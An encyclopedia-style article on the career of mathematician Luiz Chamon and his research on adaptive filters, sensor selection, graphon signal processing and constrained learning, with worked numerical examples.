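# Luiz Chamon: from signal processing to constrained machine learning

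## Career: São Paulo, Philadelphia, Berkeley, Stuttgart and Paris

Luiz Fernando de Oliveira Chamon is an electrical engineer and applied mathematician who trained in Brazil and the United States. Since January 2025 he has been an assistant professor in the Center for Applied Mathematics (CMAP) at École polytechnique, an engineering school south of Paris. His best-known work is a theory of constrained learning, which means training a model to minimise one loss while keeping other measured quantities below stated limits. The limits express requirements such as fairness between groups, robustness to small changes in the input, or safety. He has also published on adaptive filters, on choosing which sensors to read and on signals defined over networks.

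### The basic concepts

Suppose a classifier labels chest X-rays as healthy or diseased. A loss is a number that measures how bad the model's output is on one example. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Designers usually train such a model by empirical risk minimisation, which means they choose the available model with the lowest average loss on the training samples.

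A low average error can hide a high error in a subgroup. Suppose the training data cover 10,000 patients, of whom 500 are over eighty. A classifier that gets 200 patients wrong has an error of 2%, but if 100 of those patients are over eighty, the error in that subgroup is 20%. If the hospital wants the subgroup error below 5%, empirical risk minimisation has no mechanism for enforcing that limit.

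Practitioners often impose such requirements through a penalty, according to Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021). The designer multiplies the subgroup error by a fixed weight, adds it to the average loss and trains on the sum. The hospital's 5% requirement doesn't appear in that sum, so the designer has to train the model and measure the error to find out whether a given weight meets it. A weight of 1 might produce a subgroup error of 9%, while a weight of 10 might produce 1% but many more mistakes on everybody else. With five requirements, the designer has to search over five weights, and changing one can affect whether the other requirements are met. In *The Empirical Duality Gap of Constrained Statistical Learning*, Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2020) grant that penalties are practical, but they look for an alternative because of this difficulty.

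A constraint makes the limit part of the problem itself, as in minimising the average loss subject to a subgroup error of at most 5%. Such a problem is easy to write but harder to solve, and the standard tool is duality. A problem with a single unknown is enough to show how duality works.

Minimise x² subject to x ≥ 1. The answer is x = 1, where the objective equals 1. To get there without handling the constraint directly, multiply the violation, 1 − x, by a weight λ ≥ 0 and add it to the objective:

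L(x, λ) = x² + λ(1 − x)

For any given λ, this is an unconstrained problem whose minimum is λ − λ²/4, at x = λ/2. A penalty fixes the value of λ. With λ = 1, the solution is x = 1/2, which violates the requirement. With λ = 4, the solution is x = 2, which more than meets the requirement but gives an objective value of 4 instead of 1.

A multiplier, or dual variable, is a weight that the method adjusts according to how far the current solution violates the constraint. If λ starts at 0, the solution is x = 0 and the violation is 1, so the method adds 1 to λ. Now x = 1/2 and the violation is 1/2, so λ rises to 1.5, then to 1.75, and approaches 2. At λ = 2, the unconstrained problem has its minimum at exactly x = 1. The multiplier also measures how much the best attainable value changes when the constraint is tightened. Changing the requirement from x ≥ 1 to x ≥ 1.01 raises that value by about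 0.02, twice the amount of the tightening.

The value λ − λ²/4 is a lower bound on the constrained optimum for any λ, because the added term is zero or negative for every x that satisfies the constraint. The bound is 3/4 for λ = 1 and a useless 0 for λ = 4. The dual problem is to find the multiplier that gives the largest lower bound, which here is λ = 2 with a bound of 1. The duality gap is the difference between the constrained optimum and that largest bound. Both are 1, so the gap is zero.

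The duality gap is zero because x² is convex, with a graph shaped like a single bowl. The training problem of a neural network is not convex, so the gap may be positive. Even the best multiplier then gives only a bound and may not lead to the constrained solution. Most of Chamon's theory, which he came to indirectly, concerns how large the gap becomes for the models that people actually train.

### São Paulo and Lyon

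Chamon's first technical job, before university, was as a laboratory assistant at Brazil's National Institute for Space Research, where he worked for eight months in 2004, according to his curriculum vitae. He tested solar cells and helped negotiate power budgets with Chinese delegations. He studied electrical engineering at the Polytechnic School of the University of São Paulo from 2006 and received his B.Sc. in 2011. In the first half of 2009 he was an exchange student in the acoustics master's programme of École Centrale de Lyon and INSA-Lyon. According to the University of Stuttgart (2022), he also taught and consulted in Lyon on nondestructive testing, the search for flaws in a material without damaging it. One of his jobs was to design a crack detector for ceramic tiles for the building-materials company Saint-Gobain.

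From 2010 to 2013, Chamon applied his acoustics in the University of São Paulo's mechanical engineering department, on a full-size aircraft cabin simulator that the university built with the manufacturer Embraer. He worked on the system that reproduced the noise and vibration of flight. In such a system, a signal meant for one spot in the cabin also disturbs the others, so the engineer has to work out all the signals together. In conference papers from 2010 and 2011, Chamon, Sylvio Bistafa and others did this with the singular value decomposition, which factors a matrix into independent channels. He later analysed the simulator's comfort data, which came from more than 1,000 people over more than 60 simulated flights.

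Chamon began working on theory during his M.Sc., which he completed at São Paulo in 2015 under Cássio Lopes. His thesis, *Combinations of adaptive filters* (2015), deals with running together several adaptive filters, which update their own coefficients as data arrive. He and Vítor Nascimento share a patent with two others on a filter design that came out of a technology transfer between the university and the chip maker Analog Devices. Lopes, Nascimento and Chamon were still publishing together in 2023, according to the research portal of IP Paris, the federation of schools that includes École polytechnique. Around the time of his M.Sc., Chamon also made teaching videos in Portuguese on stochastic processes, which had drawn some 160,000 views by early 2026.

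### Philadelphia and Berkeley

In September 2015 Chamon moved to the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) for a PhD under Alejandro Ribeiro, which changed his work more than any later move. Ribeiro's group treated signal processing, control and machine learning as branches of optimisation. Chamon's first papers there were about choosing which nodes of a network to sample and, with the control theorist George Pappas, which sensors to read when only a few can be used. From 2018 he worked mainly on duality. He and Ribeiro applied it with Yonina Eldar to models built from a few continuous functions, and with Santiago Paternain and Miguel Calvo-Fullana, two other members of the group, to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. His reputation rests chiefly on *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (Chamon and Ribeiro, 2020), which extended the classical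 theory of what a model can learn from samples to problems with constraints.

De Oliveira Chamon's doctoral thesis, *Constrained Learning And Inference* (2021), brought together his work in signal processing and machine learning. Penn awarded the degree in 2020, but its repository dates the text to August 2021. The first half covers learning under requirements. The second covers inference problems, including sensor selection, actuator scheduling and risk-aware estimation, where the model and the probability distributions are already known and only the constraints make the problem hard. His signal processing research thus continued alongside his work on machine learning, and both halves of the thesis rely partly on duality.

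Two of Chamon's papers won awards at ICASSP 2020, the main annual conference in signal processing. The paper on the empirical duality gap won one of two student awards, according to IEEE ICASSP's *Student Best Paper Awards*. The Best Paper Award went to "Better safe than sorry", by Dionysios Kalogerias, Chamon, Pappas and Ribeiro, which addresses estimators that do well on average but occasionally miss badly. The four put an explicit limit on how much the squared error may vary and derived a formula for the best estimator under that limit. Both papers use an explicit constraint instead of adjusting the objective, the first in learning and the second in estimation.

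By then Chamon was also supervising. He guided the technical side of Luana Ruiz's doctoral work from 2019, with Ribeiro as her main adviser, and the three wrote a series of papers on graphons, the limits of sequences of ever larger networks. Ruiz is now an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University. Chamon began guiding Ignacio Hounie under the same arrangement in 2021. Hounie lists two joint papers from 2023, one on requirements that can be relaxed when meeting them would sacrifice too much performance and one on automatic data augmentation. He has since written with Ribeiro and others, but not Chamon, on constrained learning for diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. This is some evidence that the approach no longer depends on Chamon, who developed it.

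After his doctorate, Chamon stayed at Penn as a postdoctoral researcher until June 2021, then spent fifteen months as a fellow of the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing at the University of California, Berkeley. In these years he worked mainly on robustness. He and Alexander Robey, a Penn doctoral student, were joint first authors of a 2021 paper with Pappas, Hamed Hassani and Ribeiro on training classifiers to withstand deliberately chosen disturbances to their inputs. In a 2022 paper, he, Robey, Pappas and Hassani sought a balance between average and worst-case performance. His time at Berkeley probably also led to a side interest in benign overfitting, the puzzle of models that fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well. He posted a study on it in 2025 with the Berkeley statistician Peter Bartlett and two others.

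By the time Chamon and three colleagues from his old group posted their long paper on non-convex losses, they were spread across Berkeley, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Penn. They have kept working together since.

In these years he also gave a Young Investigators Lecture at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), which his biographies list among his awards. École polytechnique's *Meet Sonia Vanier and Luiz Chamon, Specialization Directors* dates it to 2021, while the biography attached to a keynote he gave in 2025 dates it to 2022. The lecture itself took place in 2022. Caltech's *2022 Young Investigators Lecture Series* (2022) lists Chamon speaking on "Learning Under Requirements" on 7 April 2022, and its *2021 Young Investigator Lectures* (2021) does not include him.

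### Stuttgart and Paris

In October 2022, the University of Stuttgart appointed Chamon an independent junior research group leader, which gave him his first group. He held the post jointly at SimTech, the university's centre for simulation science, and the local unit of the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), a network of machine learning researchers. Andreas Bulling and Ingo Steinwart, who direct the unit, told the university that his "theoretical orientation" had helped to convince the committee. But the post also moved him towards applications, and he had welcomed it for that reason, saying that data-driven solutions are "meaningless" without practical use.

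Chamon and Viggo Moro, one of his first doctoral students at Stuttgart, trained neural networks to solve differential equations by treating the laws of physics as constraints, a natural subject for a simulation centre. He worked with Mohammad Reza Karimi and Anna Korba to apply constraints to sampling, the drawing of random examples from a distribution. He and Aneesh Barthakur, another Stuttgart student, studied constraints that require a quantity to equal a target rather than stay below it. He also worked with Andrei Manolache and Mathias Niepert, both at Stuttgart, on networks that respect symmetries in the data. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, chose the papers with Barthakur and with Manolache and Niepert for oral presentation in 2025.

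He also began to teach constrained learning to other researchers, and in 2024 he gave a tutorial on it with Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and Ribeiro in Vancouver, Oxford and Lyon. Calvo-Fullana had by then moved to Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona (University of Stuttgart, *Luiz Chamon to Deliver Tutorial on Constrained Learning at L4DC Conference*, 2024). That winter ELLIS named Chamon one of its Scholars, a distinction for early-career scientists (University of Stuttgart, *Luiz Chamon Named ELLIS Scholar for Contributions to AI and Machine Learning*, 2024). The appointment began on 1 January 2025.

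On the same date he moved to France to join École polytechnique as a Professeur Monge, the school's title for a tenure-track assistant professor, according to the University of Stuttgart's *Luiz Chamon Joins École Polytechnique de Paris as Professeur Monge* (2025). His Stuttgart post had been a fixed-term research position, and the new one added regular teaching and a say in what students learn. Since September 2025 he has directed two master's programmes with the computer scientist Sonia Vanier, one on trustworthy AI and the other on large language models, graphs and their applications. He has also set up new courses on optimisation for AI and on the mathematics of data-driven decisions. A doctoral student, Gabriel Foy, joined him in November 2025 under a French scheme for joint supervision with industry, in this case with the energy company TotalEnergies.

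Chamon holds a chair from Hi! PARIS, a research centre for AI and data that IP Paris runs with the business school HEC Paris. The centre awards its chairs through an open competition, which École nationale des ponts et chaussées calls highly competitive in *Three researchers from the School within the 2026 Hi! PARIS Chairs cohort* (2026). In July 2025 he won a four-year grant from the Agence nationale de la recherche, the French research funding agency, in its programme for young researchers. The grant's title, "Beyond (Robust) Learning: Striking Compromises in Machine Learning", suggests a focus on cases where a model cannot meet all its requirements at once.

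In November 2025 he received the Shiing-Shen Chern Young Faculty Award, École polytechnique's prize for early-career mathematicians, in the same round as Annalaura Stingo. Donors to the school's foundation fund it. According to École polytechnique's *Shiing-Shen Chern Young Faculty Awards* (2023), winners receive a bonus and a research budget for three years, and the award is meant to attract and keep young mathematicians. It is therefore an internal award, and weaker evidence of his standing abroad than the ICASSP prizes. One of the first two winners, in 2023, was Alain Durmus, now his colleague at CMAP and a co-author of the other student prize paper at ICASSP 2020.

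By early 2026 Chamon listed 68 publications, with 2,415 citations on Google Scholar. IP Paris counts 1,406 citations and links its figures for individual papers to Scopus, a database that covers fewer kinds of document. The Chern award is his latest prize on record, and in September 2026 the University of Stuttgart's profile page, *Luiz Chamon*, still described him as an assistant professor at CMAP. He gave *The 5 W's and H of constrained learning* as a keynote at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2025, and again as a seminar talk for the statisticians of the Saclay plateau on 3 February 2026, as announced in Université Paris-Saclay's *Le Séminaire Palaisien* (2026). In March he was due to speak at HEC Paris in a series on law, society and AI.

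## Signal processing: combining filters, choosing sensors and learning on graphs

Adaptive filters, the subject of Chamon's master's thesis, are useful when the system they model keeps changing. A typical example is the echo canceller in a telephone, which has to estimate how a room turns the loudspeaker's signal into an echo. The echo changes whenever somebody moves.

### Combining adaptive filters

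At each step the filter receives a vector u of recent inputs and a measured signal d. It predicts d as a weighted sum of the inputs, uᵀw, where w holds its coefficients. The least-mean-squares (LMS) rule then corrects the coefficients in proportion to the prediction error:

w ← w + μ u (d − uᵀw)

For example, a filter might have a single coefficient, currently 1, when the true value is 2. If the input is u = 1 and there is no noise, the error is 1, and a step size of μ = 0.1 moves the coefficient to 1.1. A larger step size brings the coefficient close to 2 sooner, but it also makes the filter react more to noise, so the error settles at a higher level.

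Engineers can avoid this choice by running a fast filter and a slow one in parallel and mixing their coefficients as ηw₁ + (1 − η)w₂. A separate rule, the supervisor, adjusts η to reduce the mixture's error. A well-known defect of this arrangement is that after the fast filter converges, the mixture's error stays flat until the slow filter, which runs independently, catches up.

In *Combination of LMS Adaptive Filters with Coefficients Feedback*, Chamon and Lopes (2016) analysed a remedy they had proposed in 2012 with Wilder Lopes. Every L steps, both filters replace their own coefficients with the mixture, so the slow filter benefits from the fast one's progress. Earlier remedies copied coefficients only from the fast filter to the slow one, which is awkward when nobody knows in advance which will be faster. Feeding back at every step also works poorly, because both filters then start from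 the same coefficients and their outputs hardly differ. The update of η is proportional to that difference, so η almost stops changing. Values of L between 50 and 150 typically work.

Feedback also helps when the unknown system keeps changing. With L = 1, the mixture is equivalent to a single LMS filter with step size ημ₁ + (1 − η)μ₂, so adjusting η amounts to adjusting the step size. Chamon and Lopes derived the excess error that such a filter settles at:

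(μ Tr(R) σ² + Tr(Q)/μ) / (2 − μ Tr(R))

Here Tr(R) is the total input power, σ² is the noise variance and Tr(Q) measures how fast the system drifts. Raising the step size μ increases the noise term and reduces the drift term. In one simulation with ten coefficients, the drift variance fell from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ and then to 10⁻⁶, for which the formula gives best step sizes of about 0.062, 0.027 and 0.0095.

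The two filters in that simulation had step sizes of 0.08 and 0.005. Without feedback, the combination did well in the first and last phases, when one of the filters was close to the best value, and worse in the middle phase. A standard filter with a variable step size, tuned for the first phase, could not follow the best value in the last phase. The combination with feedback handled all three phases. The formula is approximate because it treats any small L as 1, and it can fail for a system that doesn't drift.

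### Choosing a few measurements

In Philadelphia, Chamon moved from processing measurements to choosing which ones to take. Suppose an engineer has 200 sensors but can read only ten. There are about 2 × 10¹⁶ possible sets, far too many to compare. Greedy search picks one sensor at a time, always the one that most reduces the remaining estimation error. This takes about 2,000 comparisons.

An error function is supermodular if sensors have diminishing returns, meaning that each sensor reduces the error at least as much when added to a small set as when added to a larger set containing the small one. A classical result from 1978 guarantees that greedy search then achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the error reduction of the best set of the same size.

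The mean-square error, which engineers usually care about, does not always have this property. For example, two independent unknown quantities with variances 9 and 1 have a total error of 10 before any measurement. Sensor A measures their sum and sensor B measures the second quantity, both without noise. B reduces the error by 1 on its own, but by 1.8 when added after A. This is because A leaves an error of 1.8, and B removes all of it, since knowing the sum and one quantity gives the other.

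Greedy search nevertheless worked well on such problems in practice, and Chamon and Ribeiro (2017), in *Approximate Supermodularity Bounds for Experimental Design*, set out to explain why. They measure the violation by a number α, the smallest ratio between what a measurement gains when added to a smaller set and what it gains when added to a larger one. In the example above, α is at most 1/1.8, or 0.56. If the best k measurements reduce the error by R, then ℓ greedy picks reduce it by at least

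(1 − e^(−αℓ/k)) R

With α = 1 and ℓ = k, this is the classical 63%. With α = 0.5, it falls to 39%, but picking twice as many measurements brings it back to 63%.

The bound would be of little use without a way to estimate α, since computing it directly means comparing all the sets again. Chamon and Ribeiro bounded it using quantities that the engineer knows beforehand. In the simplest case, where the unknowns are independent with equal variance σ² and no measurement has a signal-to-noise ratio above γ,

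α ≥ 1 / (1 + 2kσ²γ)

For ten measurements, σ² = 1 and γ = 0.01, α is at least 0.83. Ten greedy picks then achieve at least 56% of the best reduction, and twelve achieve 63%. With γ = 1, the guarantee for ten picks drops below 5%. In the sensor example, returns also diminish again if both sensors have a noise variance of 100. B then reduces the error by 0.0099 on its own and by 0.0098 after A.

The theory is therefore strongest when measurements are noisy. Chamon and Ribeiro argue that this is also when the choice of measurements matters most, because with clean measurements almost any set gives a similar error unless the measurements are highly correlated. That argument is sensible, but the bound still doesn't explain good results at low noise.

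Their work on networks shows this limitation clearly. A graph signal assigns a value to each node of a network, such as the temperature at each linked weather station, and the task is to reconstruct all the values from those at a few nodes. Chamon and Ribeiro (2017), in *Greedy Sampling of Graph Signals*, derived a similar bound for this problem and tested it on 1,000 random graphs of 20 nodes, small enough that they could find the best five nodes by checking every set. Greedy search found the best set in more than 95% of the runs when noise was high, and in almost half when it was low. In the low-noise runs, the bound on α is about two in a million, so it guarantees almost nothing.

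In a face recognition test with pictures of 152 people, greedy sampling cut the number of comparisons with stored images from 2,128 to 33 for each new picture. The error rate stayed at 1%, but the reduced system needed twelve components instead of seven to achieve it. In their experimental design paper, Chamon and Ribeiro used greedy search to choose which films a streaming service should ask new users to rate. Predictions of a user's favourite genre from 100 ratings were wrong about 25% of the time, compared with over 45% when the films were chosen randomly.

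Greedy search still has to examine every remaining candidate at each step. *Towards Accelerated Greedy Sampling and Reconstruction of Bandlimited Graph Signals* (2018) introduced a significantly faster randomised version whose error stays within a constant factor of the optimum.

### Graphons and transfer between networks

Sampling reduces the number of nodes to observe, but choosing the nodes requires the whole graph and a lot of computation on its matrix. If the graph is large or keeps changing, it is preferable to design a method on a small graph and reuse it. In *Graphon Signal Processing*, Ruiz, Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) worked out when this is justified.

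A graph filter combines each node's value with those of its neighbours, its neighbours' neighbours and so on:

y = h₀x + h₁Sx + h₂S²x + …

The matrix S records the connections and x is the signal. The coefficients h₀, h₁, h₂ don't depend on the number of nodes, so the same filter can be applied to a larger graph. Whether it has the same effect there depends on the eigenvalues of S, which act as frequencies. The filter multiplies the signal's component at eigenvalue λ by h(λ) = h₀ + h₁λ + h₂λ² + …, so it has similar effects on two graphs with similar eigenvalues.

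A graphon describes a family of graphs whose eigenvalues become similar as the graphs grow. It is a symmetric function W(u, v) with values between 0 and 1, where u and v are positions on the unit interval. Drawing a graph from it means placing n nodes at random positions and connecting each pair with probability W(u, v). As n grows, the density of every small pattern, such as a triangle, approaches a value determined by W.

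The simplest graphon is a constant, say 0.2, which connects every pair of nodes with the same probability. When the adjacency matrix of a graph drawn from it is divided by the number of nodes, one eigenvalue is near 0.2 and random variation spreads the others around zero. The others reach a magnitude of about 0.11 with 50 nodes, but only about 0.011 with 5,000. A filter with h(λ) = 5λ therefore keeps the component at 0.2 almost unchanged on both graphs, but suppresses the rest much more on the larger one. As the graph grows, the filter's behaviour approaches that of the same filter on the graphon.

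A graph neural network alternates such filters with a simple nonlinear function applied at each node. The usual functions don't enlarge differences between their inputs, so if every filter transfers with a small error, the network does too. Ruiz, Chamon and Ribeiro extended their analysis to these networks in 2020. For its result, *Graph-Graphon Filters Approximation Theorem* (Ribeiro, Ruiz and Chamon, 2020) assumes that the graphon, the signal and the filter's response all change at a limited rate, and that the filter never amplifies.

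Under these conditions, a filter that transfers well can't distinguish sharply between components whose eigenvalues are near zero, where most eigenvalues of a large graph cluster. A network that needs those distinctions may not transfer. The theory is also limited to dense graphs, in which the number of connections per node grows with the graph. In a road network, each junction joins only a few roads however large the map, so the limit is the zero graphon, which doesn't help in designing a filter.

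Ruiz and colleagues illustrated the idea on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset. They computed the coefficients of a rating predictor on networks containing only some of the users, then applied the predictor to the network of all users.

The paper had an error in one proof. Its fourth proposition relates two measures of the difference between graphons. The cut norm is the largest total difference in connection weight between any two groups of nodes, while the operator norm is the most that the difference can change a signal of unit size. The proposition states that

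cut norm ≤ operator norm ≤ √(8 × cut norm)

The authors need this because the cut norm is small when graphs converge, and a small operator norm keeps the eigenvalues close. In October 2023, Xingchao Jian, Feng Ji and Wee Peng Tay of Nanyang Technological University posted a comment that extensively corrected the results.

In *Reply to 'Comments on Graphon Signal Processing'*, Ruiz, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024) conceded that the proof was wrong and thanked Ji for finding the mistake. Their proof relied on a third quantity, the Hilbert–Schmidt norm, which is the square root of the average squared entry. They had equated this norm with the density of a two-node pattern, but in a simple graph that pattern is a single edge, whose density is the average entry.

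A random graph with connection probability 1/2 shows that the Hilbert–Schmidt norm was the wrong norm to use. Every entry of the graph's adjacency matrix is 0 or 1, so it differs by exactly 1/2 from the constant graphon, whose value is 1/2. The Hilbert–Schmidt norm of the difference therefore stays at 1/2 however large the graph becomes, while the operator norm shrinks to about 0.1 at 100 nodes and 0.01 at 10,000.

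The corrected proof uses a different operator norm, which measures inputs by their largest value and outputs by their average size. This norm is at most four times the cut norm, and the usual operator norm is at most the square root of twice this norm, which gives the factor of 8. The proposition and the theorems that rely on it therefore stand. The reply adds that the commenters' own versions of the results cover only filters of finite length, a narrower class. Jian, Ji and Tay (2023) gave their note a new subject and a new title, *A sampling construction of graphon 1-norm convergence*, and added errata to its first version. *A Short Note on Upper Bounds for Graph Neural Operator Convergence Rates* (2025), for instance, still uses the step from cut norm to operator norm.

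### From functions to constrained learning

The papers that led to constrained learning deal with problems where the unknown is a function. In spectral estimation, for example, an engineer looks for the few frequencies present in a signal. The usual methods search a grid of frequencies, and a tone that falls between two grid points can show up as many small components instead of one. Chamon, Eldar and Ribeiro avoided the grid in *Functional Nonlinear Sparse Models* (2018) by looking for a function of frequency that fits the measurements and is non-zero on as small a set as possible. This problem is not convex, but they proved that its duality gap is zero as long as no single frequency has positive weight.

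A toy problem shows how that can happen. Each of n equally weighted points gets a value between 0 and 1, and the aim is to minimize the share of points with a non-zero value while keeping the average value at least 1/2. For a multiplier λ, the lower bound on this share is λ/2 plus the smaller of 0 and 1 − λ. Its maximum is 1/2 for any n, reached at λ = 1. With one point, the true minimum is 1 and the gap is 1/2. With three points, two must be non-zero, so the minimum is 2/3 and the gap is 1/6. With 101 points, the gap is about 0.005. On a continuous interval the gap disappears, because one can set exactly half of the interval to 1 and the rest to 0.

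The choice at each point is still non-convex, but with a continuum of points, one can reach any compromise between two functions by using one on part of the interval and the other on the rest. The argument requires an objective and constraints that add up point by point, so it does not hold with a limit on the function's slope, which ties neighbouring points together. *Sparse Bayesian Deep Functional Learning with Structured Region Selection* (2026) groups these models with methods that rely on kernels or bases chosen in advance, which restricts the relationships they can learn from data.

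Ribeiro had already used the same property in wireless networks, where the unknown function is a policy that sets transmission powers according to the state of the channels. The designer might want the highest average data rate subject to a limit on average power. In *Learning Optimal Resource Allocations in Wireless Systems* (2018), Mark Eisen, Clark Zhang, Chamon, Daniel Lee and Ribeiro used a neural network as the policy and trained it with multipliers. The method alternates between two steps. It adjusts the network to increase the data rate minus λ times the power, then updates the multiplier λ, which rises whenever average power exceeds the limit. The method can estimate the gradients by trying slightly different powers and observing the results, so it doesn't need a formula for the data rate.

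A neural network can't represent every possible policy, so the gap is no longer guaranteed to be zero. Eisen and his co-authors proved that the loss is small if the network can approximate any policy closely. They tested the method in simulations.

Constrained learning reuses the structure of these two papers. Data points replace frequencies and channel states, the model replaces the power policy, and the requirements are again limits on averages. It also reuses the argument that the duality gap is zero when optimizing over functions, the bound on how much is lost by using a neural network instead, and the alternating updates of network and multipliers. The zero-gap argument does not use the greedy bounds or the graphon results. The wireless method could keep drawing new channel states during training, whereas a hospital training a classifier has a fixed set of patients and needs the limits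 to hold for patients it has not yet seen.

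## The theory of constrained learning

In 2020, Chamon and Ribeiro wrote problems like the hospital's in a general form:

minimise E₀[ℓ₀(f(x), y)] over the models f in a class H

subject to Eᵢ[ℓᵢ(f(x), y)] ≤ cᵢ for i = 1, …, m

and ℓⱼ(f(x), y) ≤ cⱼ for almost every (x, y) from Dⱼ, for j = m + 1, …, m + q

Here x is the input, such as an X-ray, y is the correct answer, and Eᵢ is an average over a distribution Dᵢ. For the hospital, D₀ covers all patients, D₁ covers those over eighty, ℓ₁ counts errors and c₁ is the 5% limit. The limits on Eᵢ are average constraints, and the limits on ℓⱼ itself are pointwise constraints. Suppose a bank wants its predictions to change little when an applicant's recorded gender changes. An average constraint would allow large changes for a few applicants if the changes for everyone else were small, but a pointwise constraint would not.

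### From PAC to PACC learning

The hospital can't compute these averages, because it knows the distributions only through its records. The goal in learning theory is therefore a model that is probably good enough. A class of models is PAC (probably approximately correct) learnable if, for any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, some procedure given enough samples returns a model whose expected loss is within ε of the best in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples needed can depend on ε and δ, but the same number must suffice for every distribution.

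PACC learning, where the second C stands for "constrained", adds that the model must nearly meet the requirements. It may exceed an average limit by at most ε, and it may break a pointwise limit on at most a fraction ε of the data. Chamon and Ribeiro's first theorem states that, for bounded losses, a class is PACC learnable exactly when it is PAC learnable. The theorem also names a method: among the models that meet the limits on the samples, choose the one with the lowest average loss on the samples. From each distribution, the method needs about

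C (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

samples. C is a constant and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. Ordinary PAC learning needs the same order of samples. Halving ε quadruples the number, while cutting δ from 5% to 1% adds less than 2% if d = 100.

The requirement applies to each distribution separately, which matters for small groups. Only one in twenty of the hospital's patients is over eighty, so the bound on the sampling error is about 4.5 times as large for that group as for all patients together.

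### Why constraints on samples can fail

Chamon, Paternain and colleagues showed in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021, journal version 2023) that the method in this theorem can fail almost surely. Their example has two candidate models, with coefficients θ = (1, 1) and θ = (1, 0). Both satisfy the true constraints, θ₁ ≥ 1 and θ₂ ≤ 1. The expected loss is 1/16 for (1, 1) and 1/8 for (1, 0), so (1, 1) is the right choice.

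The learner sees the constraints only through samples, which contain noise drawn uniformly between −1/2 and 1/2. If the noise in the samples averages τ̄, the constraints become

θ₁ ≥ 1 + τ̄θ₂ and θ₂ ≤ 1 + τ̄θ₁

For (1, 1), the better model, one constraint requires τ̄ ≤ 0 and the other requires τ̄ ≥ 0, so it satisfies both only if τ̄ is exactly zero, which has probability zero. The model (1, 0) always satisfies both constraints, so the method picks it, and its loss stays 1/16 too high however many samples there are. (The paper gives this error as 3/8, apparently by mistake.) The example relies on both constraints sharing the same noise. With separate samples, (1, 1) would satisfy both constraints a quarter of the time, still far too rarely for PACC learning.

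The error in the 2020 proof is to conclude that the chosen model is nearly optimal just because sample averages are close to true averages for all models at once. That conclusion also requires the best model to satisfy the constraints on the samples. The best model always does so when the constraints are pointwise, because a constraint that holds almost everywhere also holds on the samples, but it may not when the constraints are on averages.

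Chamon and colleagues present the example as showing a difference between PAC and PACC learning, and their main text does not mention that the example contradicts the earlier theorem. The closest thing to a correction is in *Everywhere Learning*, where Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026), including Chamon, call the 2020 notion of learnability weaker because it bounds the loss only from above.

Loosening each limit on the samples by a small amount saves much of the 2020 theorem. In the example, (1, 1) is allowed once this amount exceeds the size of τ̄, which shrinks as samples accumulate. Under the 2020 definition, this restores the equivalence of PAC and PACC learning, with the same order of samples. Only the claim about the original method is lost. Chamon and colleagues considered loosening the limits, but their newer definition also rules out a loss well below the true optimum, which a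 model that slightly breaks a limit may have.

Their later theorem instead assumes strict feasibility, meaning that some model meets every limit with room to spare. The example violates this assumption because both models have θ₁ exactly at its limit. Strict feasibility alone is not enough, because adding the model (2, 0), which meets both limits with a margin of 1 but has a loss of 1/4, would still leave the method with a loss of 1/8. The class also has to contain compromises between margin and loss, such as (1 + t, 1 − t), which has a margin of t on both limits and a loss of 1/16 + 3t/16. For small t, this model is safe from the noise and almost optimal.

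### The dual route

Neural networks are rich enough to offer such compromises, but even finding a network that satisfies the constraints on the samples can be hard. For this reason, Chamon and Ribeiro turned to the dual problem in 2020, assuming convex losses. Chamon and colleagues later dropped that assumption. They guaranteed near-PACC learning, which allows a fixed error ε₀ in the loss that no amount of data removes, but still requires the constraints to hold to within ε.

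The proof starts with a larger problem, in which the model can be any mixture of networks or any limit of such mixtures. If the losses are convex, this problem has zero duality gap by a standard result. Error rates are not convex, so for them the proof splices two functions together, as in the argument for sparse functional models. Splicing requires that the set of possible answers is finite, that no single input has positive probability, and that the function class contains every such splice.

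Going back to actual networks introduces some error. Suppose that for any function in the larger problem, some network comes within ν of it on average, and that a change in the model's output changes the loss by at most M times as much. The dual value then falls short of the constrained optimum by at most (1 + Λ)Mν, where Λ is the sum of the multipliers. With M = 1, ν = 0.01 and Λ = 3, this is 0.04. Demanding requirements have large multipliers, which increase the possible error.

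The last step replaces true averages with sample averages, which adds at most (1 + Λ)ζ. Here ζ is the largest sampling error, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The total error in the optimal value is therefore at most

(1 + Λ)(Mν + ζ)

with high probability. The order of the steps matters, because the larger problem usually contains too many functions for sample averages to be reliable for all of them. Strict feasibility keeps Λ finite. If losses lie between 0 and B and some model meets every limit with margin ξ, then Λ is at most B/ξ, or 10 for B = 1 and a margin of 0.1. A bigger network reduces ν but increases ζ, so an engineer with little data may do better with a smaller network or looser requirements.

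The algorithm alternates between training and multiplier updates, as in the wireless work. Starting with every multiplier at zero, it trains the network on the average loss plus, for each constraint, λᵢ times the excess of the constrained loss over cᵢ. It then measures that excess on the samples and updates the multiplier with a step size η:

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η × excess)

Each training step is ordinary training with penalties, so existing software can do it. In their experiments, Chamon and colleagues updated the multipliers after each pass through the data instead of waiting for training to finish. Their convergence guarantee does not cover this shortcut.

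### Two fairness experiments

Chamon and Ribeiro tested a pointwise constraint on the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether somebody earns more than $50,000 a year. When they reversed the recorded gender, a small network trained without constraints changed its prediction for about 8% of the test cases. With a pointwise limit on that change, predictions stayed the same in over 99% of cases. They concede that hiding gender from the network would have the same effect, but the multipliers also identify the people for whom the limit was hardest to meet. Among the 20% with the largest multipliers, non-white people, married people and people born outside the United States were significantly overrepresented.

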